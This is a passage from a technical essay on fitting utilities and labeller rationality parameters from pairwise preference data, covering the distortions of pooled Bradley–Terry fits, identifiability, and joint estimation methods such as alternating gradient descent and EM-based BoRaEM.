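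Zhang and Chen's alternative is to search for the ranking that maximises the number of individual choices it agrees with minus the number it contradicts. This method misordered 1.7% of pairs with 100 items and 0.3% with 500. It assumes that every rater is more often right than wrong on every pair, but it does not need a common β or a particular curve. It does not estimate utility gaps, and when the data did follow the Bradley–Terry model, it misordered 6.5% of pairs with 100 items, compared with 3.8% for the ordinary fit.

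### What the fit converges to when no utilities match

In the examples with a chain or a single common opponent, some set of utilities could reproduce every pooled win rate. When the compared pairs form a loop, usually no set can, because each labeller's own log-odds add up along a path, as the Boltzmann rule requires, but the pooled log-odds do not.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the fit converges to in this case. It finds the utilities r that minimise

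Σ q_ij × KL(P̄_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j))

where the sum runs over pairs, q_ij is the share of all comparisons devoted to that pair, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true pooled win probability and the predicted one. The result is the closest Bradley–Terry model to the data, with closeness judged mostly on the pairs that labellers compare most often. If the developer changes which pairs go out for comparison, the utilities change too, even though nobody's preferences have.

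Consider three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and let the labellers with β = 3 and β = 0.2 judge all three pairs equally often. The pooled log-odds are 1.105 for the gap of 1, 1.535 for the gap of 3 and 1.696 for the gap of 4. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.94. A fit that treats the labellers as equal gives gaps of 0.87 and 1.24, for a total of 2.11. The order is right, but the ratio of the two smaller gaps has shrunk from 3 to 1.4, even though the design is balanced. The fitted utilities also mispredict the win rates, giving 70% instead of the true 75% for the gap of 1, and 89% instead of 84% for the gap of 4.

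*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when all the log-odds are small, the fit approaches a weighted least-squares projection. This projection changes the log-odds as little as possible, in squared terms, to make them add up around every loop. In the example, it would take a third of the 0.94 off each of the two shorter legs and add a third to the long one, giving gaps of 0.79 and 1.22. These are fairly close to the exact answer, even though the log-odds in the example are not very small.

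The same paper gives a three-option case in which the fit ranks the best option below another, even though labellers compare all three pairs equally often. The cause is limited attention, but the arithmetic is the same as when the less rational labellers judge every pair that includes the best option. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses an unweighted least-squares projection to define the scores to report when the Bradley–Terry model fails. This definition does not depend on how often labellers compared each pair, but it still averages out the inconsistencies between pairs, which are the evidence that labellers differ.

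Pukdee and colleagues tested their prediction on synthetic choices among 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no utilities could match them, while keeping the closest utilities the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were about as close to this target on the altered data as on the original, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.10. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points on the altered data and 2.8 on the original. The test covers one kind of alteration, but it agrees with the theory that more data bring the fit closer to the best compromise, even though that compromise may not closely match the true choice probabilities.

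### How equal weighting wastes choices

With a finite number of choices, the pooled fit also loses precision by giving every labeller's choices the same weight. The loss is easiest to calculate when the utility gap Δ is close to zero, because compression is negligible then.

Suppose n labellers each judge the same pair m times. Near a zero gap, everyone picks each option about half the time, so the log-odds y_k calculated from labeller k's choices have a mean of β_kΔ and a variance of about 4/m. If labeller k gets weight w_k, the gap can be estimated as

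Σ w_k y_k / Σ w_k β_k

and the variance of this estimate is

(4/m) × Σ w_k² / (Σ w_k β_k)²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is smallest when each weight is proportional to that labeller's β, and it then equals 4/(mΣβ²). Equal weights give 4n/(m(Σβ)²). The efficiency of equal weighting is the first variance divided by the second:

(Σβ)² / (nΣβ²)

For two labellers with β = 2 and 0.2, the pooled fit has an efficiency of 4.84/8.08, or 0.60, so a thousand pooled choices are worth about as much as 600 fitted with the right weights. Discarding the careless labeller's choices would be better than pooling, because the careful labeller's 500 choices alone have an efficiency of 4/4.04, or 0.99.

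The efficiency depends only on how much the βs vary relative to their mean. If the standard deviation of β is half the mean, the efficiency is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.80. If none of the n labellers is reversed, the efficiency is lowest, at 1/n, when one labeller is informative and the rest guess.

Away from a zero gap, the weights come from the same slope of the log-likelihood that gave the information in a choice. With c equal to 1 if labeller k chose the first option and 0 otherwise, it is

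β_k × (c − σ(β_kΔ))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the labeller's choice and what the current estimate predicted for that labeller. Joint estimation multiplies each error by the labeller's estimated β. The pooled fit uses a multiplier of 1 and the same prediction for every labeller, so when a careless labeller slips on an easy pair, the error is large and moves the two options' estimated utilities closer together.

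Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, study this comparison for a general model in which each labeller has a precision, equal to β when the curve is logistic. They note that a fit with equal precisions generally converges to "pseudo-true" scores instead of the true ones. They prove that when precisions differ, estimating them always gives a smaller asymptotic variance than assuming they are equal.

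Comparing how much each estimate scatters around its own limit can mislead, because the limits differ. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the labellers with β = 3 and 0.2 make 500 choices each. The pooled estimate settles near 1.37, with a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate that uses the correct βs settles at 2, with a standard error of about 0.25. The pooled estimate is more precise, even relative to its size, but it settles at the wrong value. A developer who judged the two fits by how much their results varied across samples would choose the worse one.

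Joint estimation also has to use some of the data to estimate the βs, which appears in Xie and colleagues' formula as a deduction from the information about the utilities. A single choice carries Δ²σ(1 − σ) of information about β, where σ is the probability that the labeller picks the better option, and this vanishes as Δ approaches zero. Close pairs, where the right weights would help most, therefore give almost no information about what the weights should be. The 0.60 is thus the efficiency relative to an ideal that joint estimation can approach only if the labellers also judge plenty of pairs with clear gaps.

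### Labellers who choose in reverse

A labeller with a negative β distorts the fitted utilities more than one who guesses at random. Suppose two labellers with βs of 1 and −1 judge each pair equally often. Their probabilities of choosing a given option from a pair add up to 1, so its pooled win rate is always 50%. The fit therefore gives every option the same utility, even though either labeller's choices alone would be enough to recover all the differences in utility.

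Several recent models allow for such labellers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) lets β range from −1 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes rationality a function of the labeller's characteristics and the context, and interprets values at or below zero as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a signed trust parameter that serves as β. Reversing the sign of every utility and every β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so these methods need some outside reason to decide which signs are correct.

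With a reversed labeller in the pool, even a balanced design no longer guarantees that the fit ranks the options correctly. If a labeller with β = 2 and one with β = −1 judge every pair equally often, the better option wins 57.5% of the time at a true gap of 1, 52.2% at a gap of 3 and 50.9% at a gap of 4. The win rate falls towards 50% over these gaps because one labeller chooses the better option more consistently while the other chooses the worse option more consistently. If three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the middle option has an average win rate of 52.6% and the best option only 51.6%. The fit therefore ranks the middle option first, even though the reliable labeller's β is twice the magnitude of the reversed labeller's.

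When two options are very close in utility, the pooled choices rank them correctly if the labellers' βs sum to a positive number. When the options are very far apart, the pooled choices rank them correctly if more labellers have a positive β than a negative one. With two labellers at β = 0.3 and one at β = −1, the better option wins 47% of the time at a utility gap of 1 and 64% at a gap of 10. A few labellers with strongly negative βs can therefore reverse the ranking of close pairs in a dataset while the obvious comparisons still come out right.

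The efficiency formula also applies when a labeller's β is negative. With βs of 2 and −1, the pooled fit uses only a tenth of the available information about a close pair. Joint estimation would give the second labeller a negative weight, so their choices would count as evidence for the options they rejected.

### Uses that need more than a ranking

A developer loses little beyond some precision by treating unequal labellers as equal if the goal is only to rank a fixed set of options and the labellers are all better than chance and share the work evenly. In a test on texts with known reading levels, Xie and colleagues found that the pooled Bradley–Terry fit had a rank correlation of 0.340 with the true levels, compared with 0.375 for the best method that modelled unequal labellers.

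Compression can reverse a comparison of average utilities even when it keeps the options in the right order. Take the three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 4, for which the balanced pooled fit gave 0, 0.87 and 2.11. One system always produces the middle option, and another produces the best option 30% of the time and the worst otherwise. The second system has the higher true average, 1.2 against 1, but the lower fitted average, 0.63 against 0.87. Compression shrinks large gaps the most, so it understates both the value of occasional excellent results and the harm from occasional terrible ones.

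When a developer trains a language model on the fitted scores, compression alone may do only modest damage. Suppose the three options are answers that the starting model gives equally often. With the penalty strength τ set to 1, training on the true utilities would give the middle answer a probability of 4.7%. A developer who trains on the compressed scores can adjust τ until the odds between the best and worst answers are correct, but the middle answer then gets 8.5%. In both cases the best answer gets about 90% or more.

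Uneven assignment is more serious, because optimisation keeps following the wrong trade-off. A developer might train one reward model for safety on specialists' choices and another for helpfulness on crowd workers' choices, then add the two scores. If the specialists have β = 2 and the crowd workers have β = 0.5, safety gets four times its intended weight relative to helpfulness. The combined score can then rank the wrong answer first, even if each model ranks answers perfectly by its own criterion.

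One way around the problem is to use labellers' choices only for the order and get the distances from elsewhere. Xie and colleagues take scores from a separate predictive model and adjust them, with the smallest possible squared change, to agree with the ranking from the human comparisons. This avoids using compressed gaps, but the separate model must already have a sensible scale. If uneven assignment has caused a reversal in the ranking, the method also forces the predictive model's scores into the wrong order.

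## What the choices of several labellers can identify

Weighting each choice by its labeller's β would remove the distortions of the pooled fit. A developer without calibration data has to estimate the βs from the same choices used to estimate the utilities, which raises the question of whether both are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, which requires that no two values predict exactly the same choices.

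### One labeller

One labeller's choices determine only the product of β and the utility gap. A labeller who picks A over B 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2, which could come from β = 2 and a gap of 1 or from β = 0.1 and a gap of 20. Asking about more pairs does not help, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the products unchanged.

One labeller's choices determine the ratios between utility gaps. If a labeller's log-odds are 2 for A over B and 6 for C over B, then C is ahead of B by three times as much as A is, whatever the labeller's β. The choices of a single labeller who judged every option would therefore give the developer all the utilities, apart from a zero point and a unit. Combining several people's choices is harder because each person's log-odds are in a different unit.

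### A second labeller on the same pair

Suppose a second labeller has the same utilities and picks A over B 73% of the time, with log-odds of about 1. Dividing one labeller's log-odds by the other's gives

β₁(u_A − u_B) / β₂(u_A − u_B) = β₁/β₂ = log(88/12) / log(73/27) ≈ 2

The unknown utility gap cancels, leaving the rationality ratio, which is one labeller's β divided by the other's. Here the first labeller's β is twice the second's, though neither value is known. Yamagata and colleagues build their method on this cancellation, and claim that it finds the ratios "without extra calibration data or assumptions" once the utilities are shared. Shared utilities are a large assumption, and a single pair cannot test it, because the same two choice rates would appear if the labellers were equally rational and the second cared half as much about the difference.

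Even when the ratio is identifiable, it can be hard to measure. If each labeller judges the pair 100 times, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.2 to 3.4. The two options must also differ in utility, because otherwise everyone picks each of them half the time and the ratio is zero divided by zero. If the options were nearly tied, with rates of 55% and 52.5%, each labeller would need about 6,700 choices to match the precision that 100 gave before.

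A second labeller also corrects the ranking in the example where the pooled fit put *a* above *c*, although *a*, *b* and *c* had utilities 1, 0 and 3. The labeller with β₁ = 2 had log-odds of 2 for *a* over *b*, and the labeller with β₂ = 0.5 had log-odds of 1.5 for *c* over *b*. These log-odds imply that the utility gap between *c* and *b* is 0.75 × β₁/β₂ times the gap between *a* and *b*. The pooled fit assumes that β₁/β₂ is 1, but any other positive ratio fits equally well.

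If the second labeller also judges *a* against *b*, they pick *a* 62% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.5. Since 2/0.5 = 4, the first labeller is four times as rational as the second, and the gap between *c* and *b* is 0.75 × 4 = 3 times the gap between *a* and *b*. This recovers the true proportions and ranks *c* highest.

### How much overlap is enough

With M labellers and K options, there are M values of β and K utilities. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, which leaves M + K − 2 unknowns. Identifying them requires at least as many observed cells, where a cell is one labeller's choice rate on one pair. The example has 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 unknowns but began with only two cells. The extra comparison supplied the third.

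Having enough cells does not guarantee a solution. Suppose one labeller judges all three pairs among *a*, *b* and *c*, and another judges all three pairs among *c*, *d* and *e*. That makes six cells for five unknowns. But each labeller's log-odds add up, so the third pair in each set follows from the other two, and the ratio between the two labellers' rationality is still undetermined. Fixing it would require a utility gap that both labellers have judged, and they share only the option *c*.

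The common gap need not be between two options that both labellers compared. Suppose options A, B, C and D have utilities 0, 1, 3 and 4, and again let the βs be 2 and 0.5. The first labeller compares A with B and C with D, with log-odds of 2 for the better option in both comparisons. The second compares B with C, with log-odds of 1, and A with D, with log-odds of 2. The gap from A to D is the sum of the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to D. Subtracting the second labeller's log-odds for B and C from those for A and D therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the A-to-B and C-to-D gaps combined. The first labeller's log-odds for the same two gaps add up to 2 + 2 = 4, so the ratio of the first β to the second is 4.

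A general test covers all such cases. Dividing a cell's log-odds by β turns it into a linear equation:

(log-odds of labeller k for i over j) × (1/β_k) − u_i + u_j = 0

The unknowns are the M values of 1/β and the K utilities. Shifting all the utilities, or rescaling everything, always gives another solution. The data identify the rest exactly when the equations have no further solutions, which happens when their coefficient matrix has rank M + K − 2. (A labeller with β = 0 has no 1/β and needs separate treatment, but such a labeller is easy to recognise from rates of 50% on pairs that others find unequal.)

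The minimum is K + M − 2 cells. One labeller whose comparisons link all K options supplies K − 1 of them, and each of the other M − 1 labellers supplies one, from a pair with a clear gap. For 100 labellers and 1,000 options, that is 1,098 cells out of tens of millions possible. This design would be fragile because all the ratios would depend on one person's choices.

Preference data for language models often fall short even of this. If each prompt has one pair of answers, judged by one labeller, then P prompts give P cells. Each pair has its own unknown gap, so there are P + M − 1 unknowns, which is M − 1 too many. Identifying the utilities and βs therefore requires a reward model in which utility depends on features that recur across prompts. Labellers can then be compared through a shared feature even if they never see the same pair. The specialists judged only accuracy and the crowd workers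 judged only clarity, so they had no feature in common and no method could have separated their βs from the two weights. If the crowd workers had also judged some pairs that differed in accuracy, comparing their log-odds of 0.5 per unit with the specialists' 2 would have given the ratio of the two βs. The estimates still depend on how good the features are, and a model flexible enough to treat each prompt as a special case would again be unable to separate the βs from the utilities.

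The records must also show who made each choice. Without identifiers, the developer sees only that A beat B in 80.5% of comparisons, which is the average of 88% and 73% but also of 95% and 66%. Over many pairs, how the pooled rates deviate from a single Boltzmann curve gives some information about the mix of βs. But to use it, the developer has to trust the exact shape of the curve, and still would not know which labeller to weight more.

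### The table of log-odds

If both labellers judged every pair in the three-option example, their log-odds would be as follows.

| Labeller | *a* over *b* | *c* over *a* | *c* over *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each row is the list of utility gaps (1, 2, 3) multiplied by that labeller's β. The table is therefore a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. Any two rows are proportional, and so are any two columns, so one missing entry can be calculated from three others. If the first labeller never compared *c* with *b*, we can fill in 2 × 1.5/0.5 = 6 and predict that they would choose *c* 99.8% of the time.

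When no entry is missing, the same rule can be used as a test. If the first labeller did judge *c* against *b* and chose *c* only 95% of the time, the log-odds would be 2.9, but the rule requires 6. Given enough choices to rule out chance, this would show that the labellers either have different utilities or don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses a version of this table with one column per option, where each entry is the labeller's β times the option's utility. A choice depends on the difference between two entries in the same row. For 100 labellers and 1,000 options, the table has 100,000 entries but only 1,098 free numbers, so a small share of the possible comparisons can determine the whole table. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that the labeller and both options in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly at random. Random assignment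 produces the necessary overlaps once there are enough comparisons, but a project that sends medical questions to doctors and programming questions to programmers has to arrange them deliberately.

### Choosing a unit and a sign

The unit is arbitrary, so every method has to fix one. The rows below all describe the same two labellers and predict identical choices.

| Convention | *a* | *b* | *c* | First β | Second β |
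|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| First labeller's β is 1, *b* is 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Lowest utility 0, highest 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mean 0, root-mean-square 1 | −0.27 | −1.07 | 1.34 | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| The same, all signs reversed | 0.27 | 1.07 | −1.34 | −2.49 | −0.62 |

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* follows the fourth row. After each round of fitting, its algorithm centres the utilities, scales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts the βs to compensate. Xie and colleagues also normalise the scores from the joint models they test before evaluating them, because the scale is arbitrary.

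Under such a convention, a β has meaning only relative to the set of options. If a fourth option with a utility of 10 joined the three in the table, the two βs in the fourth row would rise to 7.8 and 1.95, although neither labeller had changed. Different labellers' βs from different projects therefore cannot be compared, even if both projects normalise in the same way. The ratio between two labellers' βs on the same project can still be used, because it would remain 4 after the option was added.

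The last row of the table shows the sign ambiguity that arises when β may be negative. Suppose one labeller picks A over B 88% of the time and another does so 12% of the time. The ratio of their β values is −1, so one of them is reversed, but we cannot tell which from their choices. Adding labellers does not resolve the ambiguity, because each new labeller only joins one of the two groups.

A developer can settle the sign by ruling out negative βs, but this misreads any labeller who really is reversed. The developer can instead assume that most labellers have positive βs, which is different from assuming that the βs have a positive sum. In the earlier group with βs of 0.3, 0.3 and −1, most are positive but the sum is negative, so the first assumption gives the right answer and the second reverses every utility. Knowing the order of a single pair with a clear gap in utility would also settle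 the sign, as would having one labeller whom the developer trusts to be better than chance.

Some methods settle the sign through a feature introduced for another purpose. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, gives each annotator a reliability between 0 and 1, with a prior that favours fairly reliable annotators. The prior's stated purpose is to keep estimates from becoming extreme when an annotator has made few comparisons. In any model where low reliability means reversal, such a prior also makes the solution with mostly reliable annotators more probable than its mirror image. Crowd-BT, an older model described in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, has the same symmetry because a labeller follows the utilities with some probability and the reversed utilities otherwise. Its estimates start from reliabilities measured on questions with known answers, which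 can lead to the correct solution.

### Whether β needs calibration

Choices alone can reveal the ratios between labellers' βs, but no number of choices or labellers can identify β itself. Dividing every β by the same factor and multiplying the utilities by it leaves both the choice probabilities and the ratios unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues, including Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote *Relatively Rational* with him, write in their survey that estimating β requires a calibration reward function because β is not identifiable otherwise. Their statement concerns β itself, so it is consistent with the claim that choices reveal the ratios.

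The survey supports its claim by citing a paper about a single chooser. In *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019) study a program that offers a user a short list and learns from what the user picks. They give each option a positive weight, the exponential of its utility. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the model unchanged, so the zero point of utility is arbitrary, and they fix it by setting the largest weight to 1. This version has no rationality parameter, but the supplementary material to the later version, *Preselection Bandits*, has one, called the "degree of preciseness". With only one user, there is no ratio of rationality parameters to identify, so the survey's claim is correct for the case it cites but too broad for several labellers with shared utilities.

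Two other results look like exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues, who measured β with assigned goals, remark that one could also fit β without knowing the reward function, by averaging over the possible ones. This can work for a single person in their setting because they require the squares of the colour values to sum to 1, which gives every candidate reward function the same scale. If candidates of all scales were equally plausible, the average would not favour any β.

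In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) use one person's choices between lotteries to jointly estimate a utility function for money and the size of the random error, which corresponds to 1/β. They set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and that of the largest outcome to 1, as in the third row of the table, so they estimate the error as a fraction of the utility difference between those two outcomes. Someone who cared twice as much about money and made errors twice as large would get the same estimate.

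### Fixing β with payments

Absolute β becomes identifiable when part of the utility is a known quantity. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, work this out for electricity customers whom a grid operator pays to shift when they use power. A customer's utility for a schedule is the payment minus the private cost of the inconvenience, both in money. If p is the extra payment for the second schedule and g is its extra cost, then

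log-odds of choosing the first schedule = β(g − p)

With no payment, the choices identify only the product βg. Suppose a customer chooses to run the washing machine in the evening rather than at three in the morning 88% of the time. When the operator offers €1 for choosing the night schedule, the figure drops to 73%. The log-odds have fallen from about 2 to about 1, so β is 1 per euro and the inconvenience, g, is worth €2. At a payment of €2, the customer would choose each schedule half the time.

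Landolt and colleagues analyse a simpler query, in which both schedules are the same and only the payments differ. The inconvenience cancels out, and the probability of choosing the better-paid option is σ(β × payment difference). This simplifies the proof, but it is doubtful as a way to measure β. Under the model, a customer with β = 1 per euro would turn down a free euro 27% of the time, which hardly anyone would do. If the customer takes the extra euro 99% of the time, the estimate of β is 4.6, and dividing βg = 2 by 4.6 gives an inconvenience of €0.43 instead of the true €2. They note that any pair of schedules would work in principle. A pair that makes people weigh money against inconvenience is closer to the choices that β is meant to describe.

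Payments also give different customers' costs a common unit, which overlap between labellers cannot do. The operator wants to minimise the total cost over all customers, but each customer has different costs, so there are no shared utilities from which to derive ratios. Using money as the unit assumes that utility rises in proportion to payment. Any error in a customer's β carries over to all of that customer's costs, so an estimate that is 10% too high makes them 9% too low.

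People who judge a chatbot's answers do not receive the answers as goods, and paying them to prefer one would defeat the purpose of asking. For a single reward model, the missing unit does little harm once the ratios are right, because the developer can retune the penalty strength τ to compensate. But when a developer adds together separately fitted safety and helpfulness scores, each has its own arbitrary unit, and the choices used to fit each score do not determine how many points of one are worth a point of the other. To determine that, labellers would have to compare answers that trade safety against helpfulness.

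## Algorithms that estimate utilities and rationality together

Joint estimation searches for the utilities and βs that together make the whole record of individual choices most probable. With unlimited choices, a developer could instead calculate each labeller's log-odds for a pair from the win rates, then divide one labeller's log-odds by another's to get the ratio of their βs. But most labellers see a given pair once or never. A single choice gives a win rate of 0% or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite.

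### The joint likelihood

Suppose labeller k made choice i, and let d_i be the estimated utility of the option they chose minus that of the option they rejected. The joint log-likelihood is

L(u, β) = Σ_i log σ(β_k d_i)

The formula is the same as for known βs, except that the βs are now unknowns too. Write e_i for 1 − σ(β_k d_i), the probability that the current estimates give to the choice the labeller did not make. A surprising choice has an e_i close to 1. The gradients are

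∂L/∂u_j = (Σ β_k e_i over the choices that option j won) − (Σ β_k e_i over the choices that j lost)

∂L/∂β_k = Σ d_i e_i over the choices that labeller k made

As with known βs, the gradient for the utilities multiplies each prediction error by the labeller's β.

A choice that agrees with the current utilities has a positive d_i, so its term in the gradient raises the labeller's β. A choice that goes against them lowers β. When β is positive, this effect is larger than that of an agreeing choice with the same gap in utility, because the model considers the disagreeing choice less probable. The gradient is zero when the labeller's rate of agreement with the utilities, weighting each choice by the size of its gap, equals the rate their β predicts.

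A labeller who agrees with the current utility estimates gains weight in the next update. Suppose two labellers judge pairs whose estimated utilities differ by 1, and one chooses the higher-utility option 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their best-fitting rationality parameters, β, are log(90/10), or 2.2, and log(60/40), or 0.41. When the utilities are next updated, a choice by the first labeller counts more than five times as much as an equally surprising choice by the second. The utilities therefore shift towards the opinions of labellers who already agree with them. This changes how often each labeller agrees with the utilities, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

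The procedure does not need known correct answers because careful labellers agree with one another more than careless ones do. This holds only if labellers' errors are independent. If most labellers make the same mistake, such as preferring the longer answer, the algorithm will treat the mistake as consensus and raise the βs of those who make it most consistently.

### Why the methods alternate

The function log σ is concave (it curves downwards everywhere). With the βs fixed, every β_k d_i is a weighted sum of utilities, so L is concave in the utilities, and by the same reasoning it is concave in the βs when the utilities are fixed. The loss, −L, is therefore convex in each set of unknowns when the other is fixed, so every local minimum over that set is a global one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, prove this convexity for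 any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, which includes normal, exponential and Gumbel noise.

Both halves of the problem are also familiar regressions. Fitting the utilities with fixed βs is the weighted logistic regression that a developer would use with calibrated labellers. When the utilities are fixed instead, each labeller's β can be fitted in a separate regression with the utility gap as the only feature.

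The loss is not jointly convex in the labellers' rationalities (β) and the utilities, because the model multiplies each β by a utility gap. Suppose one labeller picks A over B 73% of the time. A β of 2 with a gap of 0.5 fits perfectly, and so does a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2. Halfway between them, β and the gap are both 1.25 and the prediction is 83%, which fits worse, whereas a convex loss never rises between two minima. Fixing the unit of utility removes this family of equivalent solutions, but the loss is still not convex, because reversing the sign of every β and every utility leaves the predictions unchanged. Halfway between a solution and its reversed version, every β and every utility is zero, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

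So the methods alternate. They improve the utilities with the βs held still, then the βs with the utilities held still, and repeat.

In the example with options *a*, *b* and *c*, the utilities are 1, 0 and 3, and the labellers have βs of 2 and 0.5. Both labellers compare *a* with *b*, but only the less rational one compares *c* with *b*. If the number of choices is unlimited and equal for each labeller and pair, setting both βs to 1 gives best-fitting utility gaps of 1.11 between *a* and *b* and 1.5 between *c* and *b*. The more rational labeller chooses *a* over *b* with log-odds of 2, so fitting their β to the gap of 1.11 gives 1.81. The other labeller's β has to fit both pairs, and the best fit is 0.77. Refitting the utilities with these βs changes the gaps to 0.99 and 1.95.

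| Rounds completed | Rationality ratio | Gap from *b* to *c*, divided by gap from *b* to *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled fit) | 1 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.51 |
| True values | 4 | 3 |

The first round removes more than a third of the error in the ratio of the gaps. By round three, each round removes about 30% of the remaining error. Progress is gradual because each half of the fit holds the other half's estimates fixed, including their errors.

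### Gradient steps with logistic or normal noise

A full refit in every round is expensive with thousands of options. Jin and colleagues take one small gradient step in place of each refit. They allow either the Gumbel noise behind the logistic formula or Thurstone's normal noise, for which

P(i beats j) = Φ(β(u_i − u_j)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The same algorithm handles both, and only the gradients differ.

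Jin and colleagues' alternating gradient descent starts with all utilities equal and every β at 1. In each round it moves the utilities a short distance along their gradient, subtracts the mean utility from each, and moves the βs along their own gradient. Both steps use the values from the end of the previous round, so the updates are really simultaneous, despite the method's name. In the first round all the gaps between utilities are zero, so the βs have no gradient and the utilities move as they would in a pooled fit. If a labeller keeps choosing the option with the lower estimated utility, their β falls below zero, so the developer doesn't have to search through every possible list of reversed labellers.

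The choice of noise distribution affects how much a labeller's slips change the estimated utilities. For a labeller with a given β, a choice the model gave a 1% probability produces a log-likelihood gradient twice as large as a choice it gave 50% under logistic noise, and 3.3 times as large under normal noise. As the choice becomes less probable, this ratio never exceeds 2 under logistic noise but grows without limit under normal noise. Logistic noise is therefore probably safer when careful people occasionally press the wrong button.

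The loss in this paper also differs from the joint likelihood because it averages over each labeller's choices before averaging over labellers. This gives every labeller the same total influence, so each choice from a labeller who made 10 counts a hundred times as much as one from a labeller who made 1,000. The two versions are equivalent when everyone makes the same number of choices, as the theory assumes. When the numbers differ, the plain sum over choices makes better use of the information.

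The main theorem concerns the squared error in all the utilities and βs combined. If the algorithm starts within a distance r of the true values, the error after T rounds is at most

r²ρ^T + statistical error

where ρ is below 1. The first term shrinks by a constant factor in every round, which mathematicians call linear convergence. The second depends on the amount of data. With n options, m labellers and k choices per labeller, it is of the order of n² log(mn²)/(mk), so keeping it constant while doubling the number of options takes roughly four times as many choices.

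In the simulations, the error did fall at a steady rate and then level off. But the theorem explains less of this than it seems to, because for logistic noise it requires a starting point whose distance from the true values is within half of the smallest β. One of the simulations had three labellers with β = 5 and six with β = 1, so a start with every β at 1 was at least 6.9 from the true values, and the limit was 0.5. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method guaranteed to find a good enough start. They suggest beginning with equal or random scores, or with the scores from Rank Centrality, a quick method based on a random walk among the options.

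The logistic version of the result also requires the largest utility to be small compared with an expression that grows with the number of labellers. With the constants filled in, this requires more than 400,000 labellers per option, while the simulations had 9 labellers and 20 options.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm centres the utilities but never fixes their scale. Suppose it starts with every utility 1% too large and every β about 1% too small. All its predictions are already correct, so with unlimited data both gradients are zero and the estimates do not change, yet the theorem implies that their error should vanish. The theorem assumes that the gradient for the utilities depends only weakly on the βs, which is false in this model because a change in the βs can exactly cancel a change in the utilities. A result about the ratios, which do not depend on the scale, might well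 be provable, and the worked example behaves as such a result would predict.

### Joint estimation for agents that take advice

In *Relatively Rational*, a July 2024 workshop paper, Yamagata and colleagues apply joint estimation to several trainers who advise an artificial agent on its actions. The agent works out a policy using the utilities learned from the trainers' pairwise preferences as rewards.

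Joint estimation can also use evidence other than choices. In an earlier method from the same group, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), trainers mark an agent's actions as right or wrong. Each trainer has a fixed chance C of marking correctly, as in Erskine and colleagues' later experiments. The method estimates C by expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard technique for models with a hidden variable. Here, the hidden variable is whether the action was the best one. EM alternates between working out the probable values of the hidden variable from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those values.

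Suppose an agent has two possible actions and estimates from its own experience of rewards that one has a 70% chance of being the better action. A trainer marks that action right 8 times and wrong twice. The method starts from C = 0.5, at which the marks carry no information, so the probability stays at 70%. It then updates C to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. At this value, the marks raise the probability to 98%, which raises C to 0.79, and C soon settles at 0.80. If the agent had started with a 30% estimate for the action, the same ten marks would have led to C = 0.20 and the conclusion that the trainer was usually wrong.

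The method therefore chooses between two mirror-image explanations using the agent's own rewards, evidence that pairwise choices alone don't provide. It then averages C over the situations the agent encounters, giving more weight to those with more feedback and larger learned action values.

### BoRaEM: joint estimation by repeated least squares

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* also uses EM, but for the Boltzmann model itself. Its algorithm, BoRaEM, turns each round into a series of least-squares problems with exact solutions, so the developer doesn't have to choose step sizes.

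Write η for β_k d_i, the log-odds that the model gives to a recorded choice. The difficulty is that log σ(η) has no simple formula for its maximum when many such terms are added together. BoRaEM gets round this with an identity that Polson, Scott and Windle published in 2013:

σ(η) = ½ exp(η/2) ∫ exp(−ωη²/2) p(ω) dω

Here p is the density of a Pólya–Gamma variable, which takes only positive values. The identity lets us treat each choice as if it came with a hidden number ω. If we knew ω, the choice would contribute η/2 − ωη²/2 to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This is a parabola in η, and sums of parabolas are easy to maximise.

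**The E-step.** We do not know ω, so the algorithm replaces it with its average given the current η, which is

κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η)

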